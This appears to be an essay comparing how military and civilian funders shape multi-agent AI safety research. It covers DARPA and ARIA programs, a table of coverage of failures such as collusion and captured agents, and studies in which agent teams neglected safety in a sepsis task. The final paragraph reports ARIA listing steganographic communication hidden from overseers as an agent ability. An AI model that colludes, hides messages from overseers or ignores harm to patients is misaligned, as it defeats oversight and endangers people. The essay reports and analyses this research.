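ARIA's other relevant program, Safeguarded AI, has £59 million in funding. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the program's original plan, from early 2024, was to show that the most capable AI systems could bring economic benefits in safety-critical industries. One technical area would have paid a dedicated team to develop the machine learning this required.

David Dalrymple, the program's director, canceled the competition for that team shortly before applications closed. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI models had improved faster than he expected, so companies would probably supply the necessary abilities anyway. After he mentioned to colleagues that he would most likely choose no winner, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed.

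Dalrymple moved the program's effort into general tools for mathematical proof, whose possible uses included "auditable multi-agent systems." He favored a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration and cited DARPA's HACMS program as evidence that such software could be secure. Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive. Nora Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a "sharper focus" on tools and cybersecurity. In May 2026, ARIA issued a call for cybersecurity projects organized in sprints (*Safeguarded AI*, 2026).

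Both programs therefore moved towards computer security without a military sponsor. Dalrymple attributes the move to AI changing society sooner than he had expected and to the quicker feedback from work on information technology. Quick feedback appeals to any agency that has to show results on a schedule, so DARPA's preference for security may also come partly from its management style. Scaling Trust, however, assumes that agents have many principals, so the military mission is more likely to explain the assumption of a single commander than the preference for security. Two programs at one agency, with a chief executive from DARPA, are thin evidence for either conclusion.

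### What the programs measure

The table below compares how the programs cover the failures and risk factors that Hammond and colleagues list. "Measured" means a published target or scoring rule would register the problem. "Mentioned" means the program's documents refer to the subject but don't score it. Doubtful cases count as "mentioned". The joint call and the AI Forge challenge have no "measured" cells because neither sets a common score.

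| Problem | DICE | MATHBAC | AI Forge multi-agent challenge | Joint call | Scaling Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | measured: mission success | measured: success rate and speed | mentioned: keeping a group cooperating under attack | mentioned: "reduce miscoordination" | measured: completing the task |
| Conflict | mentioned: "conflicting and orthogonal goals" | absent: agents share a scientific goal | absent: the other side is an attacker | mentioned: "dispute resolution" | mentioned: "mutually beneficial agreement" |
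| Collusion | mentioned: scenarios that bring out collusion | absent from the scoring criteria | mentioned: an attacker coordinates captured agents | mentioned: "detection of collusion" | mentioned: "collude and cartelise" |
| Information asymmetries | mentioned: scattered, contradictory evidence | mentioned: an "oracle" to check understanding | mentioned: a captured agent's false reports | mentioned: "what to reveal to which agents" | mentioned: "information asymmetry" |
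| Network effects | measured: messages needed to recover as groups grow | mentioned: which agents communicate | absent | mentioned: "interaction topology" | absent |
| Selection pressures | mentioned: training that rewards shortcuts | mentioned: rewards for faster, cheaper agents | absent | mentioned: agents' "training data" | absent |
| Destabilising dynamics | mentioned: comparison with a traffic jam | mentioned: models of a group's stability | absent | mentioned: "stabilising volatile networks" | absent |
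| Commitment and trust | mentioned: reputation among neighbors | absent from the scoring criteria | mentioned: untrustworthy members | mentioned: "credible commitment" | mentioned: "credible commitments" |
| Emergent agency | mentioned: "controlled emergence" | mentioned: "a completely new domain language" | absent | mentioned: "collective agency" | mentioned: "safe emergent communication" |
| Multi-agent security | measured: up to 33% of agents failed or compromised | absent from the scoring criteria | mentioned: "subverted by an adversary" | mentioned: "propagation of attacks between agents" | measured: obeying security policies |

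A program can mention a problem without treating it as a danger. DARPA describes emergence in DICE and MATHBAC largely as something it wants, and MATHBAC uses rewards for speed to improve agents rather than studying those rewards as a danger. Under the joint call, by contrast, a team can win money to work solely on any one of the problems mentioned. The joint call mentions every row, which is unsurprising because its funders drew on the list.

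None of the programs measures conflict or collusion. The existing scores are mostly for coordination and security, where an evaluator can easily tell success from failure. This is also true of the civilian scores, so the military mission can't be the whole explanation.

No published defense measure rewards a group for avoiding or ending a conflict with the other side. DICE's playoffs come closest, but the listed targets don't require the testing team to score each group on its own results. If ARIA adopts its sample negotiation challenge, in which agents must reach a deal that benefits both sides, it would be the first measure of conflict in the table.

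Military funding alone doesn't explain the lack of a conflict measure, since an armed force has its own reasons to want one. Two drone patrols that misread each other could start a fight that neither commander ordered. DICE's evaluators could count the playoff rounds in which both groups completed their missions without fighting, using data the simulation would already contain.

### Nine agents and a sepsis test

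Two recent studies of AI agents, neither from a defense program, show how these measures might work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that ran on the same model, each with a project manager who divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested the finished software on 100 other patients, 28 of whom had sepsis.

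Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents were supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000. They couldn't do both. Even perfect software would have to treat 27 patients, so the lowest possible average was

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between catching sepsis and saving money, and teams favored saving money more than single agents did. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 35 or 36 points with two other recent models, and one to five points with the two less capable ones. Greater capability did not widen the gap on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest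 gap, at three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete software, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Programmers often kept to their own part of the code and ignored a failure elsewhere or left it to someone else. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. In a statistical analysis covering all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference shrank to about four points once the analysis accounted for whether anyone had tested the software, found the harm and tried to fix it.

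This makes diffusion of responsibility a plausible cause but does not prove it. An AI model classified the agents' behavior from their transcripts with access to each run's outcome, although it had to support each judgment with a quotation. The link was also much weaker in the news task. And because missing more cases always saved money, the teams made a different trade-off more than they failed at their job. The study uses the single agent's choice as the standard, which seems reasonable when a missed case is fatal.

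Group chats and mutual review did not reliably close the gap. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety document and put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change anyone's code. This combination raised the teams' score by 32 points in the same statistical model.

### Which measures would have caught it

In DICE, this failure would lower the mission success rate only if the testing team counted the neglected goal as part of the mission. The target for keeping agents in their roles might even reward the behavior that causes the failure, since a programmer who sees a fault in someone else's code and leaves it alone is staying in role. A DICE team could copy the remedy by assigning one agent to check the work as a whole, but that agent would use up messages and might not raise the team's score.

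MATHBAC's success rate has a similar problem, since it depends on what the evaluators count as success. AI Forge's challenge wouldn't apply, because nobody had subverted the agents. In Scaling Trust, a user would have to write the safety goal into the agent's security policy.

The joint call would probably not help either. All nine agents worked for one principal, and the remedy depends on that principal appointing a safety lead, so it looks like the kind of solution the call's funders exclude. Yet those funders say that most groups of agents today have a single principal. Because DARPA's measures emphasize performance and attacks and the joint call is about many principals, military and civilian funders could each leave this common failure to the other.

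The other study, *Worse Together* (2026) by Paliskara and colleagues, fits the joint call much better. In four simulated environments, it compared a single coordinating agent serving several users with a setup where each user had a separate agent with only part of the information. The separate agents often did worse, though the size of the difference, and sometimes its direction, depended on the model and the environment. Agents stopped taking part or left work unfinished, and some users' requests never reached the agent or had no effect on it. A team lead or extra guidance could restore performance, but Paliskara and colleagues note that shared workspaces may have neither.

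DICE's first-phase comparison with a coordinated group might show a similar loss of performance, but it would not show whose requests went unheard, because all the agents on a side have the same commander. Each agent's task score in Scaling Trust would reflect the unfinished work, but the program has no planned comparison with a single coordinator. That comparison matters for ARIA, which wants people to have their own agents instead of relying on one central platform. People may have good reasons to prefer this, such as privacy, but *Worse Together* suggests that they could get worse results. The joint call invites research on this question, although each team would choose its own measure.

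### Does defense money widen the field?

One reason to think program design shapes which safety problems get studied is scale. DICE plans tests with 100,000 agents. Even if a civilian team spent its entire $1 million award on computing, it would have $10 per agent for the whole project. No team in the joint call could afford to look for failures that appear only in groups that large.

Defense programs can also run longer. DICE is due to last three years and MATHBAC almost as long, while projects under the joint call end after one or two. DARPA also has experience with serious adversaries: it paid professional attackers to break into its secured helicopter. A civilian researcher who tests a reputation system with a few agents scripted to lie learns much less about how it would fail.

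Public test platforms may be defense funding's most important contribution. The joint call's funders describe the lack of realistic, repeatable testbeds as the field's first major bottleneck, and DICE's planned public simulation would help ease it. The military would then have paid for the expensive part, and anyone could use the simulation to study the neglected questions.

### Or narrow it?

A free platform also makes some questions easier to study than others. If DICE's simulation becomes the standard one, researchers will be able to publish easily on jammed radios and captured agents, but someone interested in a marketplace or a shared lake would have to rebuild most of the environment. Speech researchers studied word errors for decades partly because they had the recordings and the scoring program. A leaderboard would strengthen this effect.

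The supply of researchers may matter even more, because the civilian field is small. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that share more than $5 million, and only one mentions multi-agent networks in its title. That project's team, at the Institute for Decentralized AI, is also among the first teams in Scaling Trust. If only a few dozen groups can do this work, defense awards that keep several of them busy with loyal teams of agents and enemy attacks could noticeably reduce work on bargaining and collusion.

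Myers's results for biomedicine suggest that the awards would mostly attract people whose work already fits. DARPA is therefore less likely to draw researchers away from studying bargaining, but many specialists in agent coordination could work on either kind of problem. Nobody has data on what they would have done without the defense money, so the loss is only a possibility. The benefit of a public platform is also uncertain until DARPA releases one.

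### What civilian funders want

Company money can shape a field in the same ways. Google DeepMind and Google.org are two of the five joint funders, and Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol. The call argues that strengthening existing infrastructure is more promising than replacing "increasingly entrenched incumbents". This may well be good advice for a researcher with two years of funding, but it also suits a company whose protocol is already in use. The funders also exclude research on inequality between agents and the concentration of power because they consider these a distinct agenda. A company with some of the most capable agents would have little reason to object, although nothing public indicates that Google asked for the exclusion.

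Anthropic's fellowship program supported Srinivasan and colleagues' study, two of its four contributors work at the company, and it tested only Anthropic's models. The sponsor did not prevent an unflattering result, since the largest gap was in the company's own most capable model. Its influence is easier to see in the choice of subject. An AI company's customers buy teams of agents that work for one operator, so the company has a commercial reason to find out why such a team might fail, and less reason to study how its customers' agents treat other people's agents.

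Philanthropies have preferences too, even though they don't sell agents. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents*, an earlier pilot program, funds challenges in which agents with different abilities must collaborate. This is mainly research on coordination, and a military funder could have chosen much the same subject, although Schmidt Sciences also wants people to be able to follow what the agents are doing. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit, instead asks for ways to prevent "collusion, manipulation, or exploitation" in agreements that agents make on people's behalf.

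The civilian funders are also fairly close-knit. They credit three papers with inspiring the joint call, all from organizations among the five funders: Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation. DARPA's critics worry about managers recruiting one another, and the same worry applies here. Applicants can propose questions that aren't in the call, but representatives of the organizations that wrote it judge the proposals.

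ARIA's aims can conflict with those of the call it helps to fund. ARIA's plan for Scaling Trust lists abilities that give agents an advantage over people and ordinary software. One is steganographic communication, which hides the true nature of a message from anyone overseeing the agents. The joint call offers money for methods to detect such communication.
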